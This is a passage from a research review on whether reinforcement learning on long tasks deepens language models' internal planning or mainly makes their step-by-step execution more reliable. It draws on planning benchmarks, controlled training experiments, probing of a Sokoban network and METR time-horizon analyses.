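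The result for small puzzles shows that a model can write some correct plans directly. It could do this by reading the moves it has already written and applying a good rule for choosing the next one, without ever holding the whole plan in its hidden states.

### Two abilities that respond differently

*What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed comparison. It uses 1,040 questions about parts of planning rather than asking for whole plans. Some questions concern a single step, such as which actions are possible now or what will be true after a given action. Others concern everything that could happen later, such as whether a state is reachable or which facts must become true at some point in every successful plan.

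They tested eleven open models from the Qwen, Gemma and Granite families, with up to 27 billion parameters, and fitted a statistical model borrowed from educational testing. The version that best balanced accuracy and simplicity gave each language model two abilities, θ₁ and θ₂, and each question two difficulties, b₁ and b₂:

chance of a correct answer = σ(θ₁ − b₁) × σ(θ₂ − b₂)

Here σ is a function that turns any number into a probability. Because the formula multiplies the two probabilities, a model's strength in one ability can't make up for weakness in the other.

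Huang and colleagues call the ability θ₁ operational reasoning. It matters most for questions about what a single action does and whether a plan works, and it rose with model size and with thinking switched on. They call θ₂ structural enumeration, and it matters most for questions about what is reachable. θ₂ stayed about the same in larger models, and neither thinking nor files for recording explored states improved it.

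θ₂ may not measure foresight, so these results may not show that thinking improves single steps and leaves foresight unchanged. Listing all the actions that are possible now requires no look-ahead, yet these questions were harder on the θ₂ scale than questions about reachable states or necessary facts. The questions that are hard on this scale may instead be the ones that require a complete answer. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of thinking, because only the thinking prompts included worked examples with reasoning.

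Another experiment suggests that much of the difficulty lies in working through the possibilities. With thinking on, Qwen3.5-27B answered 56.9% of the reachability questions correctly. Its accuracy rose to 70.0% when the researchers supplied a full list of reachable states, and fell to 35.4% when they instead asked it to write a program to produce the list, mostly because the program described or explored the puzzle incorrectly.

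Huang and colleagues also trained a linear probe to predict from the Qwen3.5 models' hidden states whether a proposed answer was valid, and compared its predictions with the models' own judgements. The probe was right 66% of the time and the models 50%. On questions about the effects of an action, the probe was right and the model wrong in 45% of cases. The models therefore seem to hold some information about the puzzle that they don't use, though the probe had the advantage of being trained for exactly this task. None of these measurements compares a model before and after reinforcement learning.

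### Failing to plan or failing to carry out the plan

Researchers have disputed why models failed on the large puzzles in *The Illusion of Thinking*. The paper found that accuracy fell to nearly zero once puzzles passed a certain size, which differed between models. Just before that point, the models began to write less reasoning, although they had plenty of tokens left. Shojaee and colleagues took this as a sign of a basic limit on how well reasoning models can use extra thinking. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), which re-examines two of the puzzles, describes the drop in reasoning as a sign that the models implicitly recognised that they couldn't finish.

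In *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply written largely by Claude Opus, Lawsen (2025) blamed the models' failures on the design of the tests. Some of the river-crossing puzzles had no solution, since six or more pairs of people can't cross under the rules in a boat that holds three, but the models still scored zero on them. In the Tower of Hanoi, *n* disks require 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so the answers become extremely long. In a small test, Lawsen asked several models for a short program that would print the 32,767-move solution for 15 disks, and they nearly always got it right.

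The objection to the unsolvable crossings is correct, but it doesn't explain all the failures. Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed even with three pairs, which can cross in 11 moves, and went wrong after about four. The length limit also explains only some of the failures. By Lawsen's own estimate, the models had room to write out solutions for 12 or 13 disks, but most failed before nine. He suggests that they chose to stop early, and quotes a transcript in which a model writes that it is stopping to avoid making its answer too long.

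Neither the failures nor Lawsen's programs are much evidence about internal planning. A standard procedure gives every move in the Tower of Hanoi, and a model can write the well-known program for it without representing any particular later move. The most informative result surprised Shojaee and colleagues. When they put the solution procedure in the prompt, so the model only had to follow it, accuracy still collapsed at about the same puzzle size. Since the model no longer had to find a plan, it must have failed to carry out the one it was given.

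*SokoBench* (Monti, Nicolini and colleagues, 2026) provides an even clearer case because it removes nearly all the planning from Sokoban. The puzzle is normally difficult to plan, and the specialised network that Bush and colleagues studied learned to do that planning internally. *SokoBench* instead puts the player, one box and the goal in a straight corridor, so the only solution is to keep moving in the same direction the right number of times. DeepSeek-R1, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss-120b still became unreliable when the solution took more than about 25 to 30 moves.

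The paper's summary describes this as a limit on forward planning, but according to its analysis, the main cause is counting errors. Even with only a 2% chance of losing count at each square, a model would have about a 60% chance of solving a 25-square corridor and a 13% chance of solving a 100-square one.

A second test supports the counting explanation. Monti and colleagues had GPT-5-mini describe the corridor in PDDL and left the planning to a classical planner. Accuracy still declined with length, largely because the model's descriptions didn't match the actual corridor. The 25-to-30-move figure therefore doesn't measure the models' planning horizon. Unlike the models in the earlier study, these models didn't write less as the puzzles grew. On corridors they solved, they wrote about 30 to 50 more tokens for each additional square.

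A later model could therefore score much higher on long puzzles just by counting or tracking the state more accurately, without planning any further ahead.

### Why GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 are a poor comparison

The most striking result in the study by Corrêa and colleagues is that GPT-5 solved 205 tasks, while GPT-4.1 solved 20. They think the improvement probably comes from training on problems that require reasoning. That is plausible, but the comparison can't establish it, because the models may also differ in size, in pretraining data and in how many planning puzzles they have seen, and outsiders can't check any of this. Unlike GPT-4.1, GPT-5 also reasons at length before it answers. Even if reinforcement learning caused the whole improvement, all of it could come from this written reasoning rather than from better internal planning.

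DeepSeek-V3 and R1 are a better comparison because both come from the same base model. But in Mantenoglou and colleagues' tests, V3 was limited to 8,000 tokens and R1 to 40,000, which R1 used to reason in writing. To isolate internal planning, researchers would have to suppress R1's written reasoning and compare its plans with V3's under the same token limit. None of these puzzle studies did this. Even that comparison would test the effect of R1's reasoning training, not of training on long agent tasks.

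The choice of puzzle also matters, even if both models give only a first action and write no reasoning. In ordinary Blocksworld, a simple rule often gives a good first action. Blocksworld problems with several needed blocks in the same tower would be a better test. Sokoban positions where the natural first push leads to a dead end would also be better, because researchers could vary how many moves away the dead end is.

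## Varying the task horizon in controlled training

Researchers who train their own models can keep the starting model and the algorithm fixed and change only the number of steps in the training tasks. If long tasks teach a model to plan further ahead, a model trained on them should do better on long tasks than a copy trained on short ones.

### A world of recipes

Men and colleagues ran the most complete experiment of this kind. In their crafting world, an agent combines ingredients to make a target item in one of three domains (fantasy alchemy, livestock farming and electronic assembly). Each domain has 200 item categories in five levels, and recipes turn lower-level items into higher-level ones. The prompt lists the agent's ingredients, including some it doesn't need, but not the recipes, which the model has to learn during training.

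In one alchemy task, the agent has at most 20 steps to make a Star Elixir. The recipe requires a Ruby Matrix and a Unicorn Matrix, and the agent has neither. A Ruby Matrix is made from a Nymph Gel and a Quartz Solution, and a Nymph Gel is made from a Mithril Nugget and a Sylph Thread. The agent has the nugget and the thread, so combining them is a good first action, although the elixir is still many steps away.

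The models had about 100 million parameters and started from random weights. A task counted as short if it needed 1 to 5 steps, middle if 6 to 8, and long if 9 to 13.

Before any reinforcement learning, Men and colleagues used worked examples to train one model to write only its next action and another to first write out the chain of recipes, from the target down to ingredients it already had. Writing out these state changes raised the success rate from 89.5% to 98.9% on short tasks, by 39.3 percentage points on medium-length tasks, and by 45.8 points on long ones. Men and colleagues call this an "internalized" world model, but it is visible reasoning, because the language model writes it out at every turn.

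Writing out the recipes helped more as tasks got longer, as we would expect if the network struggles to work through a long chain of recipes in its hidden states. However, the comparison is somewhat unfair to the model that didn't write them out. Both models were trained on the same number of examples, but the written chains made the outputs more than seven times as long and stated the recipes for intermediate items. The other model had to infer those recipes from the actions, so it may have learned them less well.

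Success on long tasks also depended heavily on the length of the pretraining tasks. A model that had seen only short tasks solved 89.8% of short ones, 0.4% of middle ones and no long ones. A model that had seen all the short and middle tasks solved 2.7% of long tasks at least once in eight attempts. Including 5% of the long tasks in its training raised this to 11.5%, and including half of them raised it to 78.5%. Models that knew each step usually failed to chain many of them together, but supervised examples of long tasks taught them to do so without reinforcement learning. Some of the initial failure may have come from unfamiliar prompts, since a model trained only on short tasks has never seen a long history of actions.

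### The same training at three lengths

For the reinforcement learning experiments, Men and colleagues made three starting models of different quality. The best learned only from good examples, which work through the recipes and pick the right ingredients. The other two also learned from bad examples, which skip the reasoning with a phrase such as "Direct selection from current inventory" and pick the wrong ingredients. Half of the medium model's example types were bad, as were two thirds of the poorest model's.

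Some copies of each model learned by GRPO on short, medium or long alchemy tasks, with a reward only for making the target item. Other copies learned by on-policy distillation, in which the student attempts the task itself and is trained to match, at every token, the next-token probabilities of a teacher model that can already solve the tasks.

The table gives the average success rate over test tasks of all three lengths in all three domains.

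| Starting model | Before | Method | Trained on short tasks | Trained on middle tasks | Trained on long tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 79.3% | GRPO | 79.4% | 79.0% | 79.2% |
| | | Distillation | 77.6% | 77.9% | 78.2% |
| Medium | 26.1% | GRPO | 36.2% | 39.6% | 38.5% |
| | | Distillation | 42.7% | 41.4% | 41.3% |
| Poorest | 15.2% | GRPO | 22.6% | 14.9% | 13.6% |
| | | Distillation | 33.6% | 34.1% | 33.8% |

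From the medium start, GRPO worked at every training length. Training on longer tasks gave slightly better results than training on short ones, but short tasks alone produced most of the improvement, even on long test tasks. In electronic assembly, which the reinforcement learning did not cover, the medium model solved 0.9% of long tasks before GRPO. It solved 6.3% after GRPO on short tasks, 8.5% after middle tasks and 8.4% after long ones. The differences between the three training lengths are small, and the paper does not report how much results vary between repeated training runs.

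The distillation results support the idea that long tasks deepen planning even less. When the students received feedback on every token, the training horizon made almost no difference, whatever the starting point. They seem to have learned something they could have learned just as well from short tasks.

Men and colleagues think the medium model already contained both good and bad ways of approaching a task, and that reinforcement learning made it use the good ones more often. This selection explanation is more convincing here than in released models because the researchers put the good and bad habits into the model themselves. It also explains why the best model did not improve, since it had no bad habits to drop. They attribute the best model's remaining errors to gaps in its knowledge of particular recipes, which the small weight changes of reinforcement learning are poorly suited to fill.

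### Why long tasks can teach less

GRPO helped from the poorest starting point when the training tasks were short, but not when they were middle or long. Men and colleagues attribute this to a failure of credit assignment, which means working out which actions contributed to the final result. A long attempt mixes good and bad actions, and GRPO gives them all the same advantage.

Long tasks also give GRPO almost nothing to learn from if the model never solves them, and this simpler problem probably mattered more here. Before training, the weakest model solved about 45% of short tasks but no long tasks in any of eight attempts.

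The researchers' analysis of the weights supports this reading. At several points in training, they compared the five main directions in which the weights had changed with those of the total change by the end. Under GRPO, these directions were less consistent on longer tasks, as the credit-assignment account predicts. But when pretraining included many bad examples, some of the GRPO curves stayed at zero early in training, which suggests that the weights were not changing at all.

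Distillation on long tasks brought the same model, the weakest, to 33.8%, so neither its size nor the tasks themselves prevented it from learning. It needed more informative feedback. But a teacher that knows the answer provides far more information than a reward does, so this result doesn't show that better credit assignment alone would have been enough.

Fu, Frans and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Horizon Language Model Reinforcement Learning via Progressive Point Matching*, calculated how quickly the problem grows. They considered a task with n sub-problems, where the model solves each one with probability p once it has reached it. They then worked out the signal-to-noise ratio of a training update, which compares the average update with its random variation. With a reward only for solving everything,

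signal-to-noise ratio ∝ p^(n/2)

The number of attempts needed to average out the noise grows as the inverse square of this ratio, or p^(−n). If p is 0.8, going from 10 sub-problems to 40 multiplies the attempts needed by about 800.

Their remedy is to divide a reference solution into intermediate results and reward each segment of an attempt for the new results it reaches. An attempt that gets to the final answer by another route receives full credit, so the model has no reason to copy the reference. In theory, the signal-to-noise ratio then falls very slowly with length, and can even rise when the sub-problems are independent. In synthetic tasks, models trained with this reward learned faster than models trained with an outcome reward, and their lead grew with the number of sub-problems.

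The exponential formula assumes, among other things, that p stays the same however long the task is. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey of credit assignment, warns that no general law relates the noise to the horizon alone, because the noise also depends on how the actions are correlated and on what the algorithm compares each attempt with. The survey adds that a model may choose its strategy in the first turn and see the consequences only many turns later, so the decisions that need the most foresight are also the hardest to assign credit to.

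### Starting short and adding steps

A curriculum avoids some of these difficulties by starting with tasks the model can already solve. Motwani, Ivanova and colleagues (2025), in *h1*, tested this by joining school mathematics problems into chains. In one chain, the model must first work out that Weng earns $10 for 50 minutes of babysitting at $12 an hour. It multiplies that number by ten to get the price of a wallet, then works out that Betty needs $5 more to buy it. Finally, it uses the 5 as the number of pages in a letter and calculates how many pages James writes in a year. The model gets a reward only if the final number is right.

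One experiment trained Qwen-2.5-3B Instruct on chains of one to five problems, using a variant of GRPO. A curriculum that started with single problems and lengthened the chains by one problem at a time raised accuracy from 6.7% to 18.8% on chains of four and from 3.6% to 9.8% on chains of five. Training only on single problems did little for longer chains. Training only on chains of five did not help with long chains, and neither did a random mixture of lengths, even with as much compute as the curriculum.

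Each stage also prepared the model for the next. After training on chains of up to three problems, it solved 15.6% of chains of four, which it had not yet practised. Men and colleagues did not see this kind of generalisation to a longer horizon when they pretrained models only on shorter tasks.

Motwani and colleagues argue that the improvement involves more than accuracy on single problems. The original model solved 82.8% of those. If errors were independent, it should have solved 68.5% of chains of two, but it solved only 35.1%. They therefore model the chance of still being right after step j as

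s(j) = p × σ(j) × s(j − 1)

where p is the accuracy on a single problem and σ(j) is the reliability of everything else the chain requires, such as keeping track of earlier results. They think the curriculum improves both. Part of the gap may come from the odd numbers and unfamiliar wording that chaining produces, but a shortfall this large makes some additional difficulty plausible.

Little of that difficulty involves planning. The prompt lists the problems in order, and the model can solve Weng's without reading about Betty or James. One of Fu and colleagues' synthetic tasks needs even less foresight, because it consists of separate arithmetic puzzles that the model could solve in any order. Success on these tasks is good evidence that training can make a model more reliable over a longer horizon, but a model could complete all of them by planning only one step ahead.

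### Successes too rare to count

Men and colleagues point out that the dispute over pass@k is even harder to settle on long tasks. GRPO on middle-length tasks raised the share of long tasks that the medium model solved at least once in eight attempts from 6.0% to 21.3%. They don't think this is a new ability. The pretraining data contained correct solutions to long tasks, so the starting model may have been able to produce them, but too rarely to show up in eight attempts.

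This is a reasonable warning, although the presence of solutions in the data doesn't prove that the model could have reproduced them. The warning also makes the selection explanation harder to refute, because if the starting model never succeeds, defenders of that explanation can always say it would have succeeded with more attempts.

In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) report another controlled experiment, which provides evidence against pure selection. They pretrained a Transformer on simple rules for rewriting strings of symbols, then trained it further, rewarding only correct final answers. The trained model solved new problems that the pretrained one rarely solved even with many more attempts. Similarly, after they trained Qwen3-4B to simplify logic circuits, it found in 16 attempts valid compressed solutions that the original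 model rarely produced in 1,024.

They conclude that reinforcement learning built new strategies out of simpler steps, provided that pretraining had already organised those steps into procedures. The new strategies are relevant to internal planning because they are compressed. A model that replaces several written steps with one must either do the intermediate work inside the network or have memorised the result. However, doing several steps at once is different from preparing for a later step.

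### Planning as path-finding

*Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) analyzes planning mathematically as finding a path through a graph, a set of points joined by one-way links. In Blocksworld, each point is an arrangement of the blocks and each link is a legal move. A small model receives a start and a target and writes the points along a path between them. The proofs mostly assume that the model's choice of the next point depends only on the current point and the target, and the attention patterns of the paper's trained one-layer Transformers support this assumption.

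Under that assumption, supervised training teaches the model to copy frequencies:

probability of next point = times it came next / times this current point and target occurred together

If the training data never paired a point with a target, the formula doesn't determine what the model will do for that pair. Training on one path from A to B and another from B to C therefore gives the model no basis for inferring that C can be reached from A.

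Policy gradient methods, which include GRPO, do better because exploration produces some correct paths that were not in the original data. Wang and colleagues prove that with a reward of 1 for a correct path and 0 otherwise, each basic policy gradient update is the same as supervised training on the correct paths the model has just produced.

The same process makes the model's output less varied. They prove that variety tends to keep falling even after the model gets every training problem right, and in their experiments the model eventually wrote only one path for each start and target. Accuracy on new problems then began to fall too. A penalty for departing from the original model preserves more variety but limits how much the model can improve. This narrowing may help explain why Zhang and colleagues' trained model lost its lead over the base model when both had hundreds of attempts.

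Wang and colleagues also studied Q-learning, which gives each move a score equal to its immediate reward plus the best score available afterwards. With an outcome reward, only the last move earns anything directly, and all the earlier moves end up with the same score, whether or not they are legal. In experiments, accuracy fell to nearly zero. They fixed this by rewarding the model for reaching the target and penalising every illegal move. The scores then settle at

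score of a move = A + R − 1

A is 1 if the move is legal, and R is 1 if the target can still be reached after the move. Otherwise, each is 0. A legal move that leaves the target within reach scores 1, and an illegal move that puts it out of reach scores −1. Because all good moves get the same score, the model also continues to produce varied moves.

A model that follows this rule can write a path of any length without representing any point beyond the next one. Its weights store a table of which points lead to which targets, so it has knowledge about distant consequences, but it doesn't work out a route before it starts writing. Reinforcement learning makes the table more complete. According to this theory, a model can therefore become much better at planning tasks while its planning horizon stays at one step.

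The theory doesn't show that large models learn in the same way. The main experiments use a graph of only 100 points, and a one-layer network can do little search. An agent in an unfamiliar repository also can't rely on a memorised table of every possible state. But it may have learned more general rules of the same kind, such as that reading the failing test usually helps.

### Larger models with real tools

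Wu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents*, ran controlled comparisons on larger models using TravelPlanner. In this task, an agent searches for flights, hotels and so on, then writes an itinerary that must meet a budget and other constraints. They trained Qwen2.5 models on successful examples, which averaged 9.2 tool calls, and then applied GRPO with four different rewards.

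| Reward | 1.5 billion parameters | 3 billion | 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before GRPO) | 6.9% | 12.2% | 19.7% |
| Complete success only | 33.8% | 46.6% | 60.9% |
| Credit for complete sets of constraints | 30.1% | 48.2% | 58.9% |
| Credit for every constraint | 33.1% | 47.0% | 62.8% |
| Credit for every constraint at first, then success only | 34.9% | 49.9% | 57.0% |

The reward for success alone never came first among the four rewards, but it was never more than about three points behind, which is about the margin of error with 1,000 test tasks. Wu and colleagues conclude from the ranking that this reward is insufficient. The results look more like evidence that it can work well when the model already succeeds some of the time. They also reveal little about the effect of delay, since all four rewards arrive only at the end of the attempt.

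The choice of training tasks made a larger difference. The 3-billion-parameter model had a success rate of 49.9% after training on mixed difficulties, 45.3% after training on easy tasks only, and 25.9% after training on hard tasks only. The hard-only result resembles that of the worst-performing model in the crafting world, and Wu and colleagues similarly suggest that successes on hard tasks are too rare to learn from. That explanation fits less well here because the reward initially gave credit for each constraint met. Hard tasks also have more constraints but not necessarily more steps, so the comparison doesn't vary the training horizon.

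Larger models seemed to need less help with exploration. At 1.5 billion parameters, an algorithm designed to explore more widely reached 37.5%, compared with 30.1% for plain GRPO, but at 7 billion, plain GRPO did best. If this pattern continues, GRPO's failures in small models may make training frontier models on long tasks look harder than it is, but the study didn't test models large enough to show whether it does.

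Some evidence also suggests that the gains were specific to the task. The reward that worked best for the 7-billion-parameter model on TravelPlanner lowered the model's average accuracy on search questions from 41.9% to 36.7%. A general improvement in planning should not have lowered accuracy, although many of the search questions need little planning.

*Elastic Horizon* (2026) comes closer to varying the horizon itself. It reports GRPO runs with fixed turn limits on 7- and 14-billion-parameter agents. A limit of 50 turns helped on AppWorld, where tasks involve several apps, but hurt on the function-calling benchmark BFCL and made training unstable. A higher limit evidently helps only if the task needs the extra turns.

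### A network that plans without writing

None of these experiments looked for hidden plans. In the crafting world, the models trained with GRPO could write out the recipe chain at every turn, so they had little need to store a plan internally between turns. The evidence that reinforcement learning can produce internal planning still comes from the Sokoban-playing network of Bush and colleagues.

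That network has three recurrent layers and runs through them three times before each move. The researchers trained probes to read, for every square of the board, the direction from which the player would next step onto it and the direction in which the player would next push a box off it. Each probe had only 160 parameters and did far better than a similar probe that saw only the board, so the information must have come from the network's own computation.

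These predictions form connected routes from boxes to targets when drawn on the board. The routes grow forward from the boxes and backward from the targets at the same time. The network sometimes starts with an obvious but blocked route, then replaces it with a longer one. When the researchers made the player stand still for five moves, which gave the network 15 extra rounds of computation, the decoded plans became more accurate.

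They then tested whether the plans controlled the moves. They designed levels with a short route and a long one, and altered the hidden states to mark the short route as unused and the long one as the route to take. Making this change at the last layer caused the player to walk the long way in 98.8% of cases and push a box the long way in 80.6%. Random vectors of similar size had the same effects in 27.8% and 4.1% of cases.

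They also saved a copy of the network after every million moves for the first 50 million moves of training. Copies whose plans were easier to decode also benefited more from extra computation time. The network was trained only by reinforcement learning, so its plans must have come from that training. Nobody has carried out this whole sequence of tests on a language model. The study also included no comparison of networks trained on shorter and longer puzzles, so it doesn't show that longer tasks make internal plans deeper.

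Pretraining is one reason the result could be harder to reproduce in a language model. The Sokoban network had to learn any planning ability from scratch, while a language model has already been trained on many plans and records of people carrying them out. In *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning* (2025), a Transformer learned only to predict recorded behaviour in a small grid world, with no labels for subgoals. Linear probes could still decode the current subgoal from its hidden states, with accuracy rising from 30% to about 50% around the middle layers. If researchers found such representations in an agentically trained model, they would have to check whether the model already had them before reinforcement learning.

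The network is also recurrent, so it can keep revising a plan before it moves, whereas a language model has to write out any long chain of revisions. This difference may matter less than it seems, because Bush and colleagues also report evidence of planning in a ResNet, which has a fixed stack of layers and no recurrence, much like a single forward pass of a Transformer.

Perhaps most importantly, a language model can write down its plans, which the Sokoban network couldn't do. Writing out the recipe chain improved results by up to 45.8 points in the crafting world, so training may well improve the written plan first and leave little pressure to develop an internal one.

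The nearest equivalent for language models is *RL Teaches VLMs Where to Attend but Not How to Perceive* (2026), which applied probes to 11 checkpoints of models trained by reinforcement learning on visual games, including Sokoban. The language component's representations changed quickly early in training, while probes on the vision component were about as accurate at the end as at the start. But the probes tested for the current state of the game, not for future moves.

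The crafting world would be a good place to look for plans directly. Researchers could take the models that write only their next action, train copies by GRPO on short, medium and long tasks, and probe each copy for representations of the ingredients it will combine several turns later. They could then alter those representations to see whether the steps in between change.

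## Separating better planning from more reliable execution in long agent tasks

Controlled experiments on small models don't show how commercial agents came to finish much longer jobs. The best-known measure of that progress is the time horizon, published by the AI-testing nonprofit METR. It has grown quickly, and either better planning or steadier execution could explain the growth.

### How METR measures a time horizon

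METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method. METR pays professionals to attempt tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of the successful attempts to get each task's length. Where it has no reliable timings, it relies on estimates. An agent then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve to the results:

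chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

Here t is the task's length in human time, h is the agent's 50% time horizon, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If β is 1, an agent with a one-hour horizon will complete about a third of two-hour tasks.

The horizon does not measure how long an agent works. Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, partly because they take fewer actions, so a horizon in hours can't be converted directly into a number of steps.

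*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, Ziegler et al., 2025) introduced the time-horizon measure and estimated a horizon of about 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3. A year later, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reported horizons of about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which came out two and a half months after Opus 4.5. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 was 5.3 to 66 hours.

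The interval is so wide because few of the tasks are long enough to challenge such an agent. METR (2026) expanded its suite to 228 tasks in January, but only 31 of them take people eight hours or more. In May it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) gave a further update on 20 November. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that this update added much longer and more open-ended tasks. Some capabilities were still growing exponentially, but models remained weaker at tasks that need judgment than at coding.

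METR's note on its modelling assumptions (2026) estimates how much the choice of tasks and curve affects the results. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) estimates the effect of errors in the human times.

| Source of error | Effect on the estimated horizon |
|---|---|
| Which tasks are in the suite | Often a factor of 2 in either direction |
| Choice of curve, for recent models | 50% horizon up to 35% lower, 80% horizon up to 100% higher |
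| Systematic error in the human times | A factor of 2.3 in either direction |
| Taking people's failed attempts into account | 28–47% higher |

The growth rate is much more certain than any single horizon. METR estimated the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days, and doubling times changed by less than 10% in all of ErnestScribbler's variations.

### Growth from fewer mistakes

Suppose an agent succeeds at each step of a task with probability p, the steps are independent, and a single failure ruins the attempt. The number of steps at which it succeeds half the time is

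50% length = ln 0.5 / ln p

| Success rate per step | Steps at 50% success | Steps at 80% success |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 69 | 22 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 223 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 2,231 |

Each tenfold cut in an agent's error rate lets it complete tasks about ten times longer, even if it never looks beyond its next step. Time horizons can therefore rise a lot without better planning. Better planning could still have contributed by helping agents get more steps right.

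Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, applied the same idea to METR's data. His model assumes a constant hazard, which means that an agent that hasn't yet failed has the same chance of failing in each minute that a person would need for the task. The time horizon is then a half-life, so an agent with a 50% chance of completing a one-day task has a 25% chance of completing a two-day task. If Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 followed this model, the rise in time horizon from five hours to 12 would mean the failure rate fell from about 0.23% to 0.10% per minute of human work.

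Ord found that his constant-hazard curve fitted about as well as METR's, with one fewer parameter. His curve predicts that the 80% horizon is 0.32 times the 50% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, METR estimated an 80% horizon of 15 minutes and a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25, which Ord considered within the margin of error. But Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, while a constant hazard predicts a gap of about three times.

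Ord took the fit as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many subtasks, that failing any one of them fails the whole task, and that agents were not very good at recovering from mistakes. People seemed to do better. They succeeded about half the time on 1.5-hour tasks, and a constant hazard would have lowered their success rate to about 6% at 12 hours, but it was still above 20%. They may have been better at correcting errors, or the average may have mixed people of different ability.

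Longer tasks may also be harder for reasons other than having more steps. *Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score* treats a task's length as a difficulty rating, like a chess player's Elo rating, and finds that this explains the data about as well as Ord's model. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes differ little in how hard they are for AI. Extending a horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than from 30 minutes to five hours. In Ord's model, both require the same tenfold cut in the failure rate.

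### Whether the failure rate changes during a task

In February 2026 Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, revised his view. A new analysis had fitted a more flexible curve to METR's data:

chance of success = exp(−(t / s)^k)

Here s is a length of time that sets the overall failure rate. The hazard is constant if k is 1, falls during the task if k is below 1, and rises if k is above 1. The estimated k was below 1 for every model, mostly around 0.6, and was 0.37 for people. If agents really did become less likely to fail as a task went on, they might be learning about the task or recovering from early errors.

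k hardly changed as models improved. The failure rate fell by a similar factor at every task length, which looks more like a general reduction in mistakes than a specific improvement on long tasks.

But Zhao (2026) proves in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that such curves can't establish a declining hazard. Suppose an agent has a 90% chance of surviving each hour of an easy task and a 10% chance of surviving each hour of a hard one, and half the tasks are easy. It completes 50% of one-hour tasks and 41% of two-hour tasks. The second hour seems much safer than the first because most of the two-hour tasks the agent completes are easy ones, but the hazard is constant within every task. Ord mentioned this possibility in a footnote in 2025.

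METR's repeated attempts confirm that tasks of similar length differ a lot in difficulty. On tasks that take people 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third and failed every time on another third. With only six attempts per task, some of this could be chance, since an agent with a 10% success rate would fail all six about half the time. But Nguyen and Fithian found that in 83% of METR's sets of repeated attempts, every attempt had the same outcome, compared with about 60% expected if the attempts were independent.

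Random slips on manageable steps can't easily explain why an agent fails some tasks on every attempt. The agent may lack some knowledge or choose the same bad approach each time. Part of the growth in horizons could therefore come from agents learning to do tasks they previously always failed, which might involve planning.

Zhao used repeated attempts at the same tasks to separate differences in difficulty between tasks from changes in hazard during a task. Closer agreement between attempts at the same task implies larger differences in difficulty between tasks, which explain more of the apparent decline in hazard. After this correction, none of the main analyses showed a declining hazard with confidence. For nine of ten leading models in METR's newer data, the confidence interval included only rising hazards. But this was true for none of the ten when Zhao used only tasks with measured human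 times, so the direction remains uncertain.

The correction also assumes that the first steps of a long task are as hard as the same steps in a short one. METR records only whether an agent completes the whole task, so its data aren't enough to check this assumption. Zhao tested it in a separate experiment.

### Giving the model the plan

Researchers can measure execution alone by giving a model the plan and the knowledge it needs. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha et al., 2025) did this with a running sum. The prompt provided the knowledge, a dictionary that paired words with numbers. Each turn provided the next step of the plan, one or more of those words. The model only had to look up the numbers, add them to its total and report the result.

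Larger models stayed accurate for many more turns than smaller ones, even though the smaller ones made almost no mistakes on the first turn. Accuracy per turn also fell as the task went on, contrary to the simple assumption of independent steps with constant accuracy. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues gave models artificial histories with different proportions of wrong totals, then tested them at the same later turn. The more errors the history contained, the more likely the model was to make another. They call this self-conditioning, and it persisted in larger models. Accuracy declined even when the history was free of errors, so the length of the history also contributed.

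Qwen3 models became less accurate after seeing errors only when thinking was off. Thinking also let models carry out much longer tasks in a single response, with GPT-5 completing more than 1,000 steps and Claude 4 Sonnet 432. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may make a model aim for the right answer instead of continuing in the style of the preceding text. Another possible reason is that the software removes the reasoning from earlier turns, so the model approaches each turn afresh.

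A reasoning-trained model can therefore improve greatly on a long task that requires no planning, so a longer run with thinking on is not by itself evidence of better planning. Because real agent tasks do require choices, this result doesn't show how many of their failures come from poor execution.

Zhao also gave models the whole procedure. They received a starting digit, two lists of numbers and a rule for calculating each digit from the one before:

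next digit = a × current digit + b

Each step used the next a and b from the lists. Qwen3-8B got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 attempts when the task ended there, but in only 573 of 800 when the same task continued to step 48. For gpt-oss-20b, extending the task from 48 to 96 steps lowered the success rate on the first 48 by about 32 percentage points. The assumption behind the earlier correction therefore fails here, which could make a hazard seem to rise when it doesn't.

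The longer lists in the prompt caused most of the effect on Qwen3-8B and about half of it on gpt-oss-20b. For Qwen3-8B, the longer lists added only 144 tokens. When Zhao gave Qwen3-8B the correct value at step 24 and set steps 25 to 48 as a new task, its error rate fell back to about that of a short task.

A model can thus do worse on the opening steps of a long job even when the job requires no foresight. In a real repository, the same decline could easily be mistaken for poor planning. The earlier puzzle studies also suggest that failures need not come from poor planning, since models given the procedure for the Tower of Hanoi still failed on large puzzles.

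### What researchers see in failed attempts

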